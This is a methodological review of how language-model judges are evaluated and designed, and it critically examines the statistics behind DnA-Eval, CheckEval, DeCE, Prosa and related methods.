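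To check that the judges still caught serious failures, the team assembled 570 blatant examples. Language models drafted some of them, people reviewed every one, and the new versions of the judges flagged them all. This is little evidence of how well the judges catch moderate failures, and some judges were tested on very few examples. For a judge tested on 12, a perfect score is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%.

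The improvement from 0.6% to 49% is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain. The team checked the first set of flags with both fixed rules and human review, but checked the second set entirely by hand. It also chose the new settings using the same 2,482 cases it reports results on. Because it often changed several things at once, the study does not show how much each change contributed.

Failures were so rare that plain agreement would have been almost useless for choosing between these judges. The new versions raised 45 false alarms. A judge that flagged nothing would have made two fewer errors, by missing the 43 confirmed failures.

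Other judges err in the opposite direction. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models that check solutions to problems, 60–65% of the three best judges' errors were wrong answers they accepted. Developers therefore need the rates of both kinds of error, as well as the base rate. Human labels are still useful, since people had to confirm which of MagicSchool's flags were real.

### Labels that are wrong, coarse or divided

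In a study by Hwang and colleagues, five experts, most of them computer scientists, ranked long research reports written by different AI systems. Two experts ranked each set of three reports, with ties allowed, and they often disagreed, giving the same verdict on 55.0% of the pairs of reports. A judge that averages scores on four criteria matched the experts on 51.6%.

This judge agrees with an expert almost as often as another expert does, but neither agreement rate is high. On the pairs where the experts agreed with each other, the judge matched them only 62.4% of the time. A judge can therefore come close to the human agreement rate and still differ from the experts in many cases where they agree with each other.

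The experts disagreed partly because they valued different things. One expert's rankings mostly followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another gave much more weight to whether the sources supported the claims. Mehri and Eskenazi found similar differences among five people who rated chatbot replies. One cared most about natural wording, and another paid more attention to the use of facts. A majority label hides such differences, and a judge's departure from it may reflect another reasonable set of priorities.

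An overall preference is also too coarse to test a judge's scores on separate criteria. In one part of the study, the experts chose questions close to their own fields. The judge's coverage scores matched the experts' overall preferences on only 25.0% of pairs, but matched their ratings of coverage itself on 58.3%. The judge had looked poor at assessing coverage largely because its scores were compared with overall preferences.

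Even labels for the same criterion can refer to different things. When experts and the judge each chose which claims to check against the cited sources, they agreed on 50–63% of pairs, depending on the measure and the experts' familiarity with the topic. When both assessed the same claims in a follow-up, they agreed 69% of the time on whether the sources fully supported a claim and 75% of the time on whether each citation was relevant to it.

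Experts may also change their minds. Hwang and colleagues showed them cases where the judge had disagreed with them about relevance, along with the judge's reasons. The experts insisted on their own answer only 15–17% of the time. Otherwise they switched to the judge's answer or accepted it as a reasonable alternative. As with the labellers in the MT-Bench study, a fluent explanation may have persuaded them, so this is not a reliable count of human errors.

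The judge matched experts' overall preferences less often when they wrote their own questions on topics they knew intimately (57.3% of pairs) than when the questions were merely near their fields (65.0%). Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge resembles a general researcher more than a specialist. The evidence is thin. The figures come from 75 and 60 pairs, so the gap of about 8 points could easily be chance, and the two comparisons also used different questions, some different experts and one different system.

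Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, question whether human labels should be treated as a gold standard. They had 20 graduate-level annotators compare answers to 50 questions, with each pair shown in both orders. The verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability, and on 33.2% when they all came from one model.

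Feng and colleagues describe these figures as human inconsistency, but they gave the two orders to different people. The figures therefore mix the effect of order with ordinary differences of opinion, and do not show how often one person contradicts their own verdict. The same figures mean that people agreed on 85.5% of the easy pairs and 66.8% of the hard ones. Comparing the human rates with a language model's is also misleading, because Feng and colleagues tested the model against its own earlier verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself on 7.2% of easy pairs and 25.0% of hard ones.

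### Other answer keys also rest on someone's standard

Feng and colleagues propose SAGE, a test of judges that needs no human labels. It measures how often a judge changes its verdict when the two answers swap places, and how many verdicts would have to change to make the judge's preferences a consistent ranking. For example, if a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one verdict must be wrong.

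Consistency is necessary for accuracy but does not guarantee it. A judge that always prefers the longer answer would get a perfect score on both measures. To show that SAGE tracks accuracy, Feng and colleagues compared 13 models' results with their error rates on LLMBar and RewardBench 2, and found correlations of 0.79 to 0.89. The answer keys for both test sets depend on human decisions about which answer is better, so the evidence that SAGE measures accuracy still relies on existing human labels, even though the test needs no new ones.

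Defenders of human labels can similarly reply that every alternative still relies on standards people choose. Researchers who plant an error in a text decide that it makes the text worse, and by how much. If they use a program to check answers, they decide what it should check. These standards can still be clearer and more reliable than a quick overall preference.

The test cases in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) are explanations of why a system denied someone's request. An exact check determines whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved. An explanation can give a true reason and still fail this check if a second reason would still block the request.

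Three language-model judges each rated 2,800 such explanations. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84–89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings barely separated explanations that would work from those that would not. A working explanation had a 56–62% chance of getting a higher rating than a failing one, counting ties as half. Random ratings would give 50%. When the judges were asked whether acting on the explanation would work, this chance rose to 97% for GPT-6 Luna and 92% for Gemma-4-31B, but was only 67% for Qwen3.8-27B.

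With the exact check, the researchers could tell which judge to trust and which question to ask it without having people rate each explanation. This worked only because they had defined a good explanation as one that gets the request approved. Someone who wants to know whether the denial was fair would need a different set of correct answers.

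## The case for judging in stages: the DnA-Eval method

Li and colleagues proposed DnA-Eval partly because a judge that returns only a verdict can agree with people by luck. They do not think written reasoning solves this problem, because a model reasons differently about each item, which makes its explanations hard to check systematically. They instead ask the judge for several smaller judgements (decomposition) and calculate the verdict from them (aggregation), which gives the method its name. They published it in January 2025 at COLING, a computational linguistics conference.

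The idea for DnA-Eval came from the rubrics that teachers use for marking. A teacher with a rubric might score an essay's argument separately from its style, with a fixed share of the marks for each. Education researchers credit rubrics with making marks more consistent. A full rubric also describes what weak and strong work looks like on each criterion. DnA-Eval leaves those descriptions out, so the prompt doesn't explain how a 6 differs from an 8. Some of the crowdworkers who rated its criteria asked for more guidance of this kind.

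### The four stages

1. **Choose the criteria.** If the human labellers worked from set criteria, the judge uses the same ones. FairEval has four (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail), and MT-Bench has six. For LLMBar and InstruSum, which have no set criteria, the judge model writes three questions about what a good answer would do.
2. **Score both answers on each criterion.** The judge sees the two answers side by side and gives each a score. Each criterion gets a separate call to the model.
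3. **Set the weights.** The judge states how important each criterion is for this particular question, as percentages that should add up to 100.
4. **Calculate the verdict.** An ordinary program, not the language model, multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. The answer with the higher total wins, and equal totals are a tie.

The prompt for writing criteria comes from Zeng and colleagues. In their example, GPT-4 generated questions about whether an answer to the instruction "Give three tips for staying healthy" gives exactly three tips, whether the tips are relevant and beneficial, and whether the answer contains nothing else.

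The judge writes the criteria and weights before it sees the answers. This stops it from choosing criteria that suit an answer it already favours. But criteria written in advance can miss the one fault that separates two answers, such as an invented date in an otherwise excellent summary.

Separate calls are meant to prevent anchoring, in which one score pulls the next towards it. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found this effect when a model rated several qualities of a summary in one prompt. Some influence is reasonable, since a summary good in one respect is often good in others, but in this case the influence was strong enough to make the ratings worse.

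Keeping the scores independent also reduces the random error in their average. Suppose each of three equally weighted scores has a typical random error of one point. The typical error of the average is 0.58 points if the errors are unrelated, 0.82 if each pair has a correlation of 0.5, and one point if they are identical.

### A worked example

For answer $m$, the total is

$$T_m = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, s_{jm}$$

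where $k$ is the number of criteria, $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $s_{jm}$ is the answer's score on it.

Suppose the instruction is "Explain to a ten-year-old how vaccines work, in under 100 words". Answer A is accurate but a little difficult, while answer B is simple but contains a mistake. The table shows the totals under two sets of weights.

| Criterion | Score for A | Score for B | Weights that favour accuracy | Weights that treat accuracy and simplicity equally |
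|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8 | 6 | 50% | 40% |
| Simplicity | 6 | 9 | 30% | 40% |
| Length | 9 | 9 | 20% | 20% |
| **Total** | | | A 7.6, B 7.5 | A 7.4, B 7.8 |

The scores are the same in both cases, but the winner changes. A leads by two points on accuracy and B by three on simplicity, so A wins only if accuracy has more than 1.5 times the weight of simplicity. Changing the weights can reverse the result only when each answer scores higher than the other on at least one criterion.

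People seem to weigh criteria unequally. When Liu and colleagues had crowdworkers rank the InstruSum summaries, the rankings for overall quality agreed more closely with those for missing information (0.61) than with those for irrelevant information (0.41). A judge that weighted both criteria equally would not reflect this preference for complete summaries.

### Results for four judges

Li and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small open models, Llama2-13B and Mistral-7B. All four date from 2023, and far stronger models have replaced them, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers used all 80 FairEval pairs, 400 first-turn pairs from MT-Bench, the 319 adversarial pairs from LLMBar, and 100 pairs of InstruSum summaries.

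The two baselines each used one call per pair. In direct scoring, the judge gives each answer an overall score. In written reasoning, it writes an explanation before the scores. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each judge agreed with the human label, leaving out pairs that people called ties. Each cell lists the figures for direct scoring, written reasoning and DnA-Eval, in that order.

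| Test set | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 29.8 / 24.8 / 33.5 | 70.8 / 75.2 / 77.1 | 29.8 / 33.9 / 34.2 | 32.9 / 43.3 / 39.2 |
| InstruSum | 52.2 / 21.1 / 64.4 | 40.0 / 52.2 / 57.8 | 58.9 / 52.2 / 66.7 | 11.1 / 33.3 / 21.1 |
| MT-Bench | 71.8 / 71.4 / 74.8 | 74.4 / 76.7 / 78.4 | 71.4 / 72.1 / 74.8 | 61.1 / 66.7 / 67.4 |
| FairEval | 60.6 / 36.4 / 65.2 | 42.4 / 54.5 / 59.1 | 56.1 / 53.0 / 56.1 | 62.1 / 54.5 / 62.1 |

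DnA-Eval beat direct scoring in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and test set and tied in the other two, with an average gain of 6.7 percentage points. It beat the better of the two baselines in 12 combinations, tied in two and lost in two, with an average gain of 2.0 points. The second comparison is slightly unfair to DnA-Eval, because picking the higher baseline score each time partly selects for luck. Still, a single call with the right prompt achieved much of DnA-Eval's gain over direct scoring.

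However, the best prompt varied by model. Written reasoning helped GPT-4 on every test set, but it cut GPT-3.5's agreement on InstruSum from 52.2% to 21.1%. DnA-Eval never did worse than direct scoring in this table, which is the best argument for it in these results.

### The 39.6% improvement

The paper's abstract reports "improvements up to 39.6%". This is a relative gain for GPT-4 on FairEval, where agreement rose from 42.4% to 59.1%. The increase is 16.7 percentage points, about 39% of 42.4.

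The FairEval result is based on a small number of pairs. All the FairEval percentages in the table are consistent with a set of 66 pairs, which would mean that GPT-4 agreed with people on 28 pairs with direct scoring and 39 with DnA-Eval, a gain of 11. With written reasoning alone, it would already have agreed with them on 36. Including the pairs that people called ties, the counts out of 80 are 37 for direct scoring, 40 for written reasoning and 41 for DnA-Eval.

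Relative gains also look largest where the baseline is worst. Mistral-7B's agreement on InstruSum rose by 90%, more than the headline figure, but only from about 10 of 90 pairs to 19. GPT-4's baseline on FairEval was also poor, since a coin toss would agree with people on half of the untied pairs.

GPT-4's strong position bias on these pairs may have contributed to that low baseline. Wang and colleagues randomised the order of the answers and averaged over 100 runs, which gave 52.7% for direct scoring with ties included. Li and colleagues do not report swapping the order, and their figure for direct scoring is 46.3%. DnA-Eval's 51.3% is also slightly below Wang and colleagues' result. The two papers may have used different versions of GPT-4, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that DnA-Eval was compared with a weak baseline.

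How easily chance could produce a net gain of 11 pairs depends on how many verdicts changed. If DnA-Eval corrected 16 verdicts and made 5 correct ones wrong, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. If it corrected 21 and made 10 wrong, the figure would be about 7%.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their test sets are too small for a single run to show much statistical significance. After repeating the experiments with two more random seeds, they found significant differences from direct scoring, at the 5% level, in 13 of the 16 combinations. The exceptions were GPT-3.5 on LLMBar and both open models on FairEval. But rerunning a judge on the same questions mainly measures how much its verdicts vary between runs. Three runs on 66 pairs are not equivalent to 198 separate pairs, so they provide little evidence of how the method would do on new questions.

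### Where the method did not help

Llama2-13B and Mistral-7B gained nothing on FairEval. Li and colleagues suggest that these models may have seen the test set in training, because both came out after it. This explanation is not convincing, because a model that had memorised the answers should have done well with any method, and Llama2-13B agreed with people on only 56.1% of the untied pairs.

Mistral-7B did better with written reasoning than with DnA-Eval on LLMBar and InstruSum, the two test sets for which the judge had to write its own criteria. A weak model may have struggled with that stage, but poor criteria can't be the whole explanation, because crowdworkers rated Mistral's criteria about as highly as GPT-4's.

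On LLMBar, three of the four judges stayed well below 50% with every method. The benchmark includes pairs selected because they had misled GPT-3.5, which put that model at a particular disadvantage. Even so, improving from 29.8% to 33.5% does not make GPT-3.5 a usable judge.

GPT-4's result on MT-Bench depends on whether ties are included. Without ties, DnA-Eval raised agreement from 74.4% to 78.4%. With ties, it lowered agreement from 67.8% to 65.3%, or by 10 pairs in 400. Li and colleagues argue that GPT-4 detected subtle differences between answers that people had called equal, and describe this as superhuman ability. It may have done so in some cases, but weighted totals with decimals rarely tie, whether or not the judge has detected a real difference.

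The InstruSum results are a poor test of whether DnA-Eval helps a judge choose between summaries of similar quality. Li and colleagues compared summaries by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because they considered the two systems similar in ability, but Liu and colleagues had found a large difference. On a scale from 1 to 5, people's rankings gave GPT-4 an average of 3.97 and GPT-3.5 an average of 2.90, the third-largest gap among the ten possible pairings of systems. People therefore probably preferred GPT-4's summary in most pairs, and a judge could have scored well just by recognising that model's style.

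### Two corrected verdicts

To see where the gains came from, Li and colleagues examined pairs that direct scoring got wrong and DnA-Eval got right. In one, the instruction is to play Sheldon from the comedy *The Big Bang Theory* and give an opinion on hand dryers without starting with a phrase like "As Sheldon". One answer starts with exactly those words. With direct scoring, GPT-4 gave that answer a 9 and the other an 8.

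When GPT-4 scored the six criteria separately, the answer that broke the rule scored one point higher on each of accuracy, detail and creativity. The answer that followed the rule scored one point higher on helpfulness and two points higher on relevance, and they tied on depth. Relevance had the largest weight, 25%, so the answer that followed the rule won by 8.05 to 7.8. Each answer's six scores add up to 47, so equal weights would have produced a tie.

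The second example compares two podcast scripts that both got a 9 with direct scoring. When each criterion was scored separately, the scripts tied on three criteria, but one got a 9 for detail and the other an 8. Detail had a weight of 20%, so the more detailed script led by 0.2. The paper prints the totals as 9.8 and 9.6, but the listed scores and weights give 9.3 and 9.1, which leaves the same script ahead.

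These examples show how separate scores can correct a wrong verdict, but not how often they introduce an error. The paper does not include a similar analysis of pairs that direct scoring got right and DnA-Eval got wrong.

GPT-4's weights vary sensibly between tasks. On MT-Bench, it gave creativity an average weight of 19.9% for writing and 6.4% for maths, and accuracy 17.7% for writing and 29.4% for maths. Li and colleagues conclude that all four models adjust their weights in this way, but their figures for Llama2-13B do not support that. Its weight for creativity hardly changed, and its weight for accuracy was slightly lower for maths (20.6%) than for writing (22.3%).

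Llama2-13B's weights also often failed to add up to 100%. Its average weights for role-play questions add up to about 144%. This does not affect the verdicts, because both answers get the same weights, and scaling every weight by the same factor does not change which answer scores higher.

### Adding up the scores

Li and colleagues also tested a version without the calculator. They put the scores for each criterion into a new prompt and asked the judge for an overall score for each answer. Excluding ties, agreement was lower than with the calculator in all 16 combinations, by an average of 6.5 percentage points. With ties included, agreement was higher with the calculator in all but two cases, both on MT-Bench. GPT-3.5's agreement was the same either way, and GPT-4's was slightly higher without the calculator (66.8% against 65.3%).

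Without the calculator, average agreement across the 16 combinations was only 0.1 points higher than with direct scoring. Splitting the judgement into criteria therefore barely improved average agreement when the model had to combine the results itself.

GPT-4 was an exception, in that most of its gain came before the calculator was used. Across the four test sets, its average agreement was 56.9% with direct scoring, 65.1% when it combined the separate scores itself, and 68.1% when the calculator combined them. Written reasoning in a single call reached 64.7%, so using separate scores improved on that by only 0.4 points when GPT-4 combined them and by 3.4 points when the calculator did.

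Li and colleagues attribute the difference to language models' weakness at arithmetic, but their experiment does not isolate that cause. They prompted the judge for an overall score, not a sum, and apparently did not give it the weights. The calculator's totals are also more finely graded than the scores a judge usually gives. Calculating totals with equal weights would have shown how much the weights themselves contribute, but the paper does not report such a test.

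Results from an earlier method are weak evidence in the other direction. In *CoAScore*, Gong and Mao (2023) had ChatGPT list qualities related to the one it was judging, score the text on all of them in one call, and then use those scores to give a final rating. On a set of stories, they compared this rating with a plain average of the separate scores. The table shows the rank correlation of each with human ratings.

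| Number of criteria | Plain average | ChatGPT combines the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.315 | 0.316 |
| 10 | 0.410 | 0.414 |
| 20 | 0.401 | 0.411 |

The differences give no sign that ChatGPT combined scores badly, though they are tiny and a plain average is not the same as a weighted sum. When Gong and Mao replaced the scores with random ones, the final ratings became much worse, so the model was using the scores.

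The two methods also rest on opposite views of how criteria relate. Gong and Mao think that judging each quality in isolation wastes information, because qualities such as fluency and coherence tend to go together. DnA-Eval separates the calls so that one score cannot influence another. Both views can be right if the qualities are related but models exaggerate the relationship, as the research on anchoring suggests.

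### More criteria and more calls

When the judge has to write its own criteria, DnA-Eval uses three. Li and colleagues tried other numbers, and the method still generally outperformed direct scoring. Agreement tended to rise as they added criteria, though unevenly, and GPT-4's agreement on InstruSum fell. They recommend testing different numbers on a small sample first, and suggest that future versions vary the number by question.

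Each extra criterion requires another call. Across the 899 test pairs, DnA-Eval used 5,375 calls per model, about six per pair, compared with one for direct scoring. With GPT-4, the cost rose from $14.77 to $51.36, and with GPT-3.5 from $0.74 to $4.51. Li and colleagues estimate that human labels would have cost $492, assuming $15 an hour. That estimate is probably too low because it counts only reading time, about 2.2 minutes per pair. The people who labelled FairEval took about three minutes per pair.

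The more important comparison is with other ways to use six calls, such as asking the judge for an overall score six times and averaging the scores, which also reduces random error. Li and colleagues did not do this for either baseline, so their results cannot separate the benefit of splitting the judgement from the benefit of asking more often.

Results from Wang and colleagues suggest that much of DnA-Eval's gain over direct scoring comes from querying the model more than once. On FairEval with ties included, their six-sample method raised GPT-4's agreement by 8.2 points over direct scoring, compared with 5.0 points for DnA-Eval. Their method cost 3.2 times as much as direct scoring, while DnA-Eval cost 3.5 times as much across its four test sets. Both methods still matched the majority human label much less often than individual labellers did (71.7%), although the labellers' own votes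 helped decide that majority.

A better prompt can also do more than extra calls. Zeng and colleagues tested the same June 2023 version of GPT-4 on the same adversarial LLMBar pairs. They report averages over four subsets of different sizes. Weighting those subsets by their number of pairs makes the results comparable with DnA-Eval's:

| Method | Calls per verdict | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring (DnA-Eval paper) | 1 | 70.8% |
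| Plain comparison (LLMBar paper) | 1 | 71.2% |
| DnA-Eval | 5 | 77.1% |
| Comparison with general rules | 1 | 81.0% |
| Comparison with general rules and self-written criteria | 2 | 83.4% |

The two simplest methods gave almost the same result, which makes the rest of the comparison more credible. Under the general rules, the judge should put following the instruction first and should not reward answers for including more than the instruction asks for. LLMBar's answer key is based on the same priorities, so the rules have an advantage here that they might not have on other tasks.

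The last method in the table is the closest to DnA-Eval. GPT-4 wrote up to three questions about what a good answer would do, then compared the two answers once with all the questions in mind, without separate scores, weights or a calculator. This method agreed with the key about 6 points more often than DnA-Eval did. On these pairs, telling the judge what to look for seems to have mattered more than making it score each criterion separately.

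## Other ways of splitting a judgement, and the results claimed for them

DnA-Eval scores each criterion on a scale. Other methods replace the scale with yes-or-no questions, or divide the answer into statements and check each one. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), who surveyed this work in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, sort the designs by how finely they divide a judgement. A holistic design gives one overall verdict, an analytic design scores several qualities separately, and an atomic design checks only whether a text meets each of many small requirements.

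### Early designs, 2023–2024

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, had the judge write its own evaluation steps. The model reads a description of the task and the criterion, lists the steps, then follows them to give a score, usually from 1 to 5. With GPT-4 as the judge, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.514 with people's ratings of summaries, well above earlier automatic measures. *Towards the Holographic Characteristic of LLMs for Efficient Short-text Generation* (2026) uses the method to score chatbot replies separately on informativeness, coherence and how human they sound. The judge outputs only a score, though, so a 2 for coherence does not show which step the text failed.

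*FActScore* (2023) divides the answer instead of the criteria. It breaks a long text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks each against a chosen source. The score is the share of facts that the source supports. A biography with only two facts scores 100% if the source supports both, because FActScore measures precision (how much of what the text states is correct) but does not measure recall (how much of what it should state is there). *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists among the score's assumptions that every fact is equally important, so a wrong middle name lowers a biography's score as much as a false criminal conviction.

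*Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation* (Saha, Levy and colleagues, 2023) describes a close forerunner of DnA-Eval. The judge writes criteria after seeing only the question, then scores both answers on one criterion per call. It merges the results by adding up the scores or writing a final verdict. The process runs in both answer orders, and conflicting verdicts count as a tie.

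The Branch-Solve-Merge experiments, unlike the DnA-Eval ones, include a comparison with another method that uses the same number of calls. The judge was Llama-2-70B, an open model from 2023, and the test was the writing questions in MT-Bench. A single direct comparison agreed with people 43% of the time. Listing criteria and applying them all in one call also gave 43%. A majority vote over repeated verdicts gave 52%, and Branch-Solve-Merge gave 55%. Repetition alone therefore achieved 9 of the 12 points gained. The percentages imply about 300 comparisons, so the last 3 points come from about nine verdicts and could easily be chance. Saha and colleagues report a larger gain on science questions, from 46% to 72%, but without a majority vote for comparison.

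The evidence on position bias is stronger. Swapping the order of the answers changed Llama's verdict in 52% of direct comparisons, 36% of majority votes and 17% of Branch-Solve-Merge verdicts. Giving each answer one overall score lowered the rate to 30%, so scoring explains some of the improvement but probably not all of it. GPT-4's rate was 17% both with and without Branch-Solve-Merge, while its agreement with people rose from 59% to 62% with the method.

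CoAScore scores related qualities before it scores the target quality. In late 2023, Gong and Mao reported that its scores correlated better with people's ratings than scores produced by judging the target quality alone, on tasks ranging from dialogue to translation.

*InFoBench* (2024) turned instructions into checklists of questions. For the instruction "Make a questionnaire to help hotel guests write hotel reviews", the judge decides whether the text is a questionnaire, is meant for hotel guests, and would help them write reviews. A model's score is the share of requirements it meets across the test set. The set has 500 instructions and 2,250 questions, according to *TOWER* (2024), a later paper that adds weights. Without weights, a page of tips for hotel guests could get credit for two of the three requirements even though it is not a questionnaire.

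### CheckEval: yes-or-no questions for general qualities

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *CheckEval*, extended checklists to qualities such as coherence and fluency, which apply to almost any text. They presented the work at EMNLP, a computational linguistics conference, in 2025. They argue that a judge has no clear rule for telling a 3 from a 4, so different models use the same scale differently. CheckEval replaces the scale with 20 to 33 questions for each quality:

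1. People divide the quality into parts. Fluency, for example, becomes formatting, grammar, completeness and readability. The researchers kept this step for people because language models often strayed from the test set's own definitions.
2. People write "seed" questions for each part, worded so that "yes" always means a better text. There are 15 for SummEval, the set of news summaries.
3. GPT-4o adds questions about related points and more specific versions of the seeds. From a question about whether all words are spelled correctly, it produces one about sentence fragments and another about the spelling of names. This raises the SummEval total to 122.
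4. GPT-4o removes questions that repeat another, do not fit the quality, or would not signal a better text if the answer were "yes". It removed 11, which left 111.
5. The judge answers the questions, and the score is the share of "yes" answers. A text with 15 out of 20 gets 0.75.

Filtering made little difference, raising the average rank correlation with people's ratings on SummEval from 0.479 to 0.482. The judge answers many questions in one call, because a pilot test found no noticeable advantage in asking them separately. The questions have no explicit weights, but a part with ten questions counts twice as much as a part with five, so a part's weight depends partly on how many variations GPT-4o wrote.

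Lee, Kim and colleagues compared CheckEval with G-Eval using 12 judges, ranging from open models with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4o. Both methods judge each quality separately, so the experiment tests yes-or-no questions against a five-point scale. It provides little evidence on how splitting a judgement compares with giving one overall verdict.

The average rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.40 to 0.48 on SummEval and from 0.48 to 0.55 on Topical-Chat, a set of chatbot replies. The paper's abstract gives an improvement of 0.10, more than the rise in rank correlation on either set. All 12 judges improved on SummEval and 10 improved on Topical-Chat, where Qwen2.5-72B and Mistral-Small did worse.

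Almost two-thirds of the SummEval gain came from the three judges with the lowest G-Eval correlations. Mistral-Small's correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.45, while GPT-4 Turbo's rose only from 0.51 to 0.52. GPT-4o was also among the three. With G-Eval it did worse than its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini (0.32 against 0.45), which suggests that the G-Eval prompt suited some models badly.

The comparison also favours CheckEval because both methods took only one sample per text, using a setting that makes a model's output partly random. Random errors partly cancel out across CheckEval's 25 answers, but not in G-Eval's single score. Averaging several G-Eval scores per text would have shown how much of the gain comes from the questions themselves.

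The larger claim is about agreement between judges. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha and a version of kappa for more than two raters, first for G-Eval and then for CheckEval. The three best judges, chosen separately for each method, are those whose scores correlated most with human scores.

| Judges | SummEval, alpha | SummEval, kappa | Topical-Chat, alpha | Topical-Chat, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
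| All 12 | 0.09 → 0.48 | 0.19 → 0.48 | 0.06 → 0.45 | 0.34 → 0.45 |
| 3 large open models | 0.05 → 0.67 | 0.16 → 0.67 | 0.01 → 0.67 | 0.51 → 0.67 |
| 3 small open models | 0.06 → 0.24 | 0.10 → 0.24 | 0.04 → 0.17 | 0.16 → 0.17 |
| 3 best judges | 0.07 → 0.65 | 0.23 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.57 | 0.56 → 0.57 |

The abstract reports an average improvement of 0.45, which matches the gain in alpha averaged over all the groups in the paper. The gain in kappa is smaller, and on Topical-Chat the three best judges agreed with each other about as well using G-Eval as using CheckEval. CheckEval's alpha and kappa are almost identical, which suggests that the researchers calculated them from individual yes-or-no answers. If so, the figures compare agreement on a two-way choice with agreement on a five-point scale, where judges have more ways to differ. The result is consistent in direction, but its size depends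 heavily on the measure.

CheckEval did best on good texts. On summaries that people rated 3 or higher for fluency, its average correlation was 0.34, compared with 0.16 for G-Eval. It did worse than G-Eval on the fluency of poor summaries, possibly because people had rated general readability while its questions checked grammar and formatting. It was also poor at separating bad chatbot replies from very bad ones by their use of facts, because both failed nearly every question.

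### DeCE: criteria from an expert's answer

CheckEval uses the same questions for every text in a test set, but a good answer to a legal question depends on the particular statutes and cases involved. Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, proposed DeCE, which takes its criteria from an expert's reference answer to each question. The experts mark what an answer must contain and what is merely helpful. The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then calculates two scores:

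$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{statements the reference supports}}{\text{all statements in the answer}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{required points the answer covers}}{\text{all required points}}$$

One question is about the expert affidavits that a patient must file in a malpractice suit in Minnesota. The judge divides a model's answer into six statements, including the two statutes it cites, the deadlines for two affidavits and a court case. The reference supports four of them, so precision is 4/6, or 0.67. The judge also extracts four required points from the reference: a particular court case, the statute that governs dismissals, and the rules for the first and second affidavits. The answer covers three, so recall is 0.75. The missing point is probably the court case, since the answer cites a different one.

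To get a single number, Yu and colleagues use the F2 score, which gives recall more weight than precision:

$$F_2 = \frac{5 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{4 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The Minnesota answer scores 0.73. If its precision and recall were the other way round, it would score 0.68.

Four US legal experts, each with at least ten years' experience, took part in the evaluation. They scored precision and recall for 100 answers, which five models had written to 20 questions. DeCE's F2 scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the experts' F2 scores, while a judge that gave one grade from 0 to 4 had a correlation of only 0.35. The experts also gave overall grades to GPT-4o's answers to all 224 questions in the dataset, and there the result reversed:

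| Judging method | Correlation with experts' F2 scores | Correlation with experts' overall grades |
|---|---|---|
| DeCE | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| One overall grade | 0.35 | 0.59 |

Each method did better when the experts had scored answers the same way the judge did. The main result therefore shows that DeCE can reproduce experts' detailed checks, but not that it comes closer to their overall opinion of an answer. Only one expert scored each answer, so the study cannot show how well the experts agree with one another.

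DeCE's advantage over other split scores came from recall. GPTScore, an older method that Yu and colleagues adapted to rate precision and recall directly, matched the experts' precision scores as well as DeCE did (0.69 for both). On recall, DeCE reached 0.80 and GPTScore 0.56. A checklist of required points seems to help a judge notice what is missing, but dividing the answer into statements brought no measurable benefit in this comparison.

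Experts reviewed all 979 criteria that the judge had extracted. They changed 12% of them, rejected 7 and added 20. They accepted the full list without changes for only 54.5% of the questions. Yu and colleagues conclude that experts need to check the criteria only lightly, but at that rate someone would still have to read every list.

The work comes from Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research tools. The dataset is private, so outsiders cannot repeat the study. One of the five models was the company's own legal version of Llama, and three of the DeCE researchers later helped build the company's Thomson models, described in *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026). The company therefore has a commercial interest in how legal answers are graded, although the results for its own model were mixed. When each answer was given a single grade, the legal Llama received the fewest top marks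 (17%, compared with 71% for Gemini 2.5 Pro). DeCE gave it the highest typical precision, about 0.50, but lower recall than the larger models. Gemini's typical precision was about 0.42, but it did not necessarily make more mistakes, because an answer also loses precision when it cites a valid case that the reference omits, which penalises thorough answers.

### Prosa: three judges, one ranking

In *Prosa*, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) tested whether yes-or-no criteria make a ranking depend less on the judge. They collected responses from 16 models to 1,000 real chatbot conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. GPT-5.2 wrote roughly 13 criteria for each conversation. Three judges (GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Sabiá-4) then graded every response, once with a score from 1 to 10 and once by answering yes or no to each criterion.

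When the judges gave overall scores, the two that differed most put only 7 of the 16 models in the same position. They matched on 14 when they used yes-or-no criteria, and all three judges produced the same ranking after the researchers filtered the criteria. The improvement is smaller than it looks from these counts, because the average rank correlation between judges was already 0.986 with overall scores, and most of the disagreements were about models next to each other in the ranking.

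The match on 14 models is better evidence than the perfect match, because the filters used results from the same 16 models and three judges. One filter removed criteria that the two best models failed and the worst model passed. Filtering removed 35% of the criteria and widened the average gap between neighbouring models by 47%. But removing criteria that every model passes or fails widens the gaps automatically, because those criteria don't distinguish between models.

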